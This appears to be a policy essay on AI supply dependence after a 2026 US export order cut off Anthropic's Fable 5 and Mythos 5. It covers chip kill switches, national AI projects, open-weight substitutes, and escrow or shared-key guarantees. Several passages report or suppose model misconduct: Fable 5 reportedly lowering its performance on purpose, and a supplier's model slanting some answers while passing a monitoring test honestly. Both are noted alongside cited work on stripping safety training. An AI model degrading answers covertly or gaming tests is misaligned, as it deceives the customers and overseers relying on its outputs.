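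Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way to listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* uses the same example and adds that only one commercial phone ever included the chip. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The flaw is a reason to doubt built-in controls, though it is better evidence that users can evade them than that hackers will take them over.

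The designs for flexible guarantees answer several of Nvidia's objections. The mechanism would be published, so it would not be a secret backdoor. The circuits that respond to tampering would be separate from the guard processor, so no message from outside could set them off. Several governments could share the power to issue licences. An expiring licence also differs from the switch that Reber describes because it does not depend on the chip receiving a command to stop, so a hacker who got into the network could not send one.

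The single point of failure moves to the licensing office. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. An attacker who destroyed the key, or a government that ordered the office to stop signing, could halt every chip that depended on the key once its current licence ran out. Sharing the key among governments makes theft and abuse harder but gives more parties a chance to delay a renewal.

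Nvidia's customers already depend on its restraint to some extent. The company signs the firmware for its chips and, if Petrie and Aarne are right, could write a version that needed regular permission to run. Customers could refuse to install it, but they would then miss later security fixes. Nvidia has also moved away from the purely optional software it recommended in 2025, since foreign neoclouds will have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool reports on chips but cannot stop them, so the company can still say it sells no kill switch.

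## How importing countries respond to AI that others can switch off

A company that hosts its AI model can cut off a foreign customer without a switch inside a chip. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with an American export order, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that the "kill switch" had become real. The council gave two earlier examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 because of an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him.

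The law professor Théodore Christakis objected to reading the June order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Washington gave a security reason and American customers lost the models too. But a foreign customer planning ahead cares more about whether another order could cut off its access.

### What governments said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never a good idea to have only one option (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The European Commission warned that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). In India, which had been through the Tarapur cut-off, *The Anthropic Suspension* (Singh, 2026) called for heavy investment in Indian AI.

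Close ties with Washington did not protect anyone from losing access. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, yet British customers lost them along with everyone else. Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency only days before the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

Austria proposed that the EU host Anthropic within its borders, as Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported on 28 June. This would have been difficult because the order also covered sending the two models abroad. The French council concluded that hosting on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

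A country may have little control over the AI computers on its territory. Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a "control plane", the software that starts machines and decides who may use them. The researchers warned that these companies, or their governments, could disable the servers remotely.

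G7 leaders met in France the week after the order and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which chosen countries or companies could use advanced American models for cyber defence. President Macron argued that the United States had a commercial reason to agree, because nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment (Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to Newsday (2026). The scheme would restore access, but if Washington chose the partners, it could also remove them.

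### National models and public contracts

Many governments had started to reduce their dependence before June. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. He was writing less than three weeks after the suspension, so the suspension can't explain most of these projects. The Commission had already proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The French council wanted stronger preferences, and rules to make it easier for customers to switch suppliers.

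The EU continued its effort after the suspension. In July it invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will combine public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory (the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the project has initial funding of more than €1 billion and is expected to start work between April and June 2027.

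The laboratory will struggle to catch up on that budget. Private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone, more than 200 times as much. The laboratory will also be late by the EU's own estimate. The EU's envoy for industrial AI said on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)), and 5 to 14 of those months will remain when the laboratory opens.

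British politicians disagreed about whether to build a national model. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said that the institute could lead a team to train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister, Baroness Lloyd, preferred that Britain specialise in parts of the industry that other countries could not do without. The government's £1.6 billion plan gives £1.1 billion to AI hardware and £500 million to British AI companies.

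Tarassenko's model would be safe from a foreign cut-off, but at that price it would probably not match Fable. The minister's plan could give Britain something to bargain with, but only once foreign companies depended on British chips. The Oxford researchers proposed sharing the cost of an advanced model with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. That would make a competitive model more affordable, but each country would depend on the others to keep paying.

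Private customers can respond faster, by making it easier to change suppliers. The research firm Gartner advised them to design their software to work with any model, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. A bank that followed this advice would keep its instructions, test cases and records outside any one supplier's system and regularly check that a second model could do the work.

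### Damage to American exports

The suspension came while the administration was recruiting companies for its American AI Exports Program. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main staff author of the order creating the programme, said that its strategy was evidently "no longer relevant to decision makers", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). In the same article, one person in the industry predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI, and Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association thought the order looked somewhat like "picking winners and losers".

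White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected allies as well as the United States. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with Fable and said the company's conduct had damaged the government's trust (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the order might be a one-off.

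If officials believed that attackers could use the bypass, they had a reason to act quickly, and allies would have benefited too. But the R Street Institute complained that the government had published no criteria and given no notice.

Hoefer thought that American companies still had reason to join the programme, though Axios said they would have to plan for the possibility that a government decision could suddenly remove part of their package. The effect on foreign buyers' confidence is hard to measure and may take years to show up in sales. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, compares the two episodes. Snowden's disclosures led Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology, and European judges later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Yet American companies still dominate cloud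 computing 13 years later, so anger at Washington does not reliably predict what customers will buy.

### How far behind the substitutes are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap from benchmark scores. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

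| Replacement for a hosted American model | How far behind | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's hosted American model | Often little or nothing | The rival or Washington |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | Nobody, once the customer has a copy |
| Ergo | About 6 months | Nobody, once the customer has a copy |
| A model from the planned European laboratory | No model yet | The laboratory and its member governments |

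A customer that loses the best hosted model today can download Kimi, which is about as good as the best model available three months ago. If that gap holds, in another three months the customer can download a model as good as the one it lost. The supplier will have something better by then, but the customer will never be more than three months behind. A threat to cut the customer off is therefore much weaker than it would be if the substitutes were years behind.

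The same gap limits how long a supplier can keep a dangerous ability from others. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If the cybersecurity gap holds, a model with similar hacking skills will become available to download between early December 2026 and early January 2027, and anyone will be able to run it without filters or logs. Hosting Fable still gives defenders about six months to repair their software.

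Averages can make a substitute look better than it is for a particular job. Three months may be a long time to be behind for a bank whose attackers have the newest model. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased closed models. And Chinese developers could stop publishing their weights, which would leave customers with working copies that slowly become outdated. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is among the laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. If such copying has helped keep the gap small, stopping it would widen the gap.

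Chinese models are already common in American business. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the companies using them (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, November 2026). The report attributes this to low prices, good performance and ease of adaptation. These companies had little reason to fear an export order, so the spread of Chinese models can be explained without the threat of a kill switch. The chairmen consider the models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that removing the models later would take years, so a customer can come to depend on a model even when its developer cannot turn it off.

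### Whether selling chips ties customers to American AI

Supporters of exports expect buyers of American hardware to become customers for American models too. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, equated winning the AI race with market share. David Sacks warned that China would otherwise win much of the world with Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, compared AI to 5G telephone networks, where Huawei won customers because Western companies did not offer a convenient package.

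AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) rejects the comparison because Huawei's 5G equipment has to be used with Huawei's software, whereas a country that buys Nvidia's chips can run anyone's model on them. By one count, Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. The article also argues, against Sacks, that Huawei could not yet meet demand within China, although that was a year ago. Ball himself had acknowledged that the United States might subsidise a foreign data centre that ends up running Chinese models.

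The critics are right about models, but chip sales do create some dependence. Customers get used to Nvidia's software, and chips stay useful for the most advanced work for only about three or four years. A government that refused to sell replacements would have real influence over a country that wanted to train its own models, though the effect would be slower than India's loss of uranium. It would have much less influence over a country that only wanted to run a downloaded model on chips it already had.

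Hosted services tie customers to an American model more directly, because employees get used to it and programmers build other software around it. AI Frontiers favours renting out chips in American data centres over selling them, since the supplier could then check its customers and stop dangerous uses. Renting would give the United States more control, but after June it is also harder to persuade governments to accept it, because those worried about a cut-off would hold neither the chips nor the weights.

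### What the supplier can see and change

A customer of a hosted model also has to trust the supplier while the service is running. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, warned in January 2026 that American authorities could demand data stored in Britain by Microsoft and Amazon, because American law binds both companies. Moving data to a local server does not remove that risk if an American company still controls the data.

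The supplier can also change a model's behaviour remotely. The French council describes how Fable 5 reduced its own performance when it detected repeated attempts to train an imitation. This protects Anthropic from copying, but the same method could give a foreign ministry slightly worse answers than an American one. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will openly offer different countries different versions of the same model. Some allies already fly less capable versions of American fighter aircraft. Those aircraft stay much the same after delivery, but a supplier can weaken a hosted model at any time.

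A ministry could look for such changes by asking the same few hundred questions every week and comparing the answers. This should reveal a general decline, but it would probably miss a change that affected only one subject, such as a trade dispute with Washington. A supplier that recognised the test could also answer it honestly while slanting its other answers. The French council's examples of American pressure all involve customers losing a service, and none involves answers slanted to favour the US government.

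An open-weight model running on the customer's own machines sends nothing to its developer and stays the same until the customer changes it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told Axios that this made Chinese open-weight models fairly safe as a back-up for some purposes. The developer could still have trained in a political bias or a tendency to write insecure code. The customer can test for these flaws for as long as it likes without the developer watching, but it might not find them.

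### What guarantees would cost in safety

**Several suppliers.** Using more than one supplier protects a customer from one company's failure without requiring any supplier to give up its safeguards. But suppliers lose some of their power to enforce those safeguards, because a customer that one company bans for misuse can move to a less strict competitor. Protection against a cutoff ordered by the US government also requires at least one supplier outside American control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions push users towards services that nobody supervises. It cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns workplace rules, and governments may respond differently to export controls, but the June order gave them a reason to look for other suppliers.

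**Notice periods.** A supplier could promise to keep serving a customer for, say, 30 days after announcing a cut-off. That would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order regardless of its contracts. The US government would have to make the promise itself. If it had given 30 days' notice on 12 June, Anthropic could have added its new filter before the deadline, and customers might never have lost Fable. But the bypass would have stayed open for more than two weeks. A hostile customer could also use the notice period to collect answers for training an imitation model. An exception for emergencies would reduce both risks, but the government would probably have invoked it in June.

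Chicago Policy Review proposes an agreement with allies that would set out when the United States may restrict access to AI models and how it would protect them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit who else could use the models. Allies could plan around published conditions more easily than around a letter that arrives without warning, even if the conditions still allowed an immediate stop in an emergency.

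**Copies held in escrow or by the customer.** The supplier could give a copy of the weights to a third party, which would release it to the customer if the service stopped. This resembles a nuclear fuel bank, except that fuel for a power reactor needs further enrichment before it can go into a bomb, while released weights are ready to use. Gomes cites Qi and colleagues, who undid much of a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. The supplier would also have one more copy to protect from theft, and could not recall it after release. An escrow agent outside the United States might need an American licence to receive the weights.

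Depositing only models at least seven months old would be safer, because anyone could already get roughly the same hacking skills from an open-weight model. The customer would lose the newest abilities but keep a model that worked with its existing software. The supplier would still have to check each model for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where open-weight models may be further behind.

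**Shared control of keys.** If the weights are on protected chips in the customer's country, several governments could each hold a share of the key that lets the chips run the model. Suppose the United States holds two of five shares and three allies hold one each. If any three shares are enough to renew permission to run the model, the allies can keep it running without the United States, which needs one ally's support to stop it. If renewal takes four shares, the United States can stop the model alone.

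No division of the shares can both guarantee the allies' access and let the United States stop the model on its own. Under the three-share rule, Washington would have to convince an ally that a danger was real before it could stop the model, and it might have to reveal secret evidence to do so. Under the four-share rule, it could act by itself, as it did in June, and the allies would gain only a formal place in the system.
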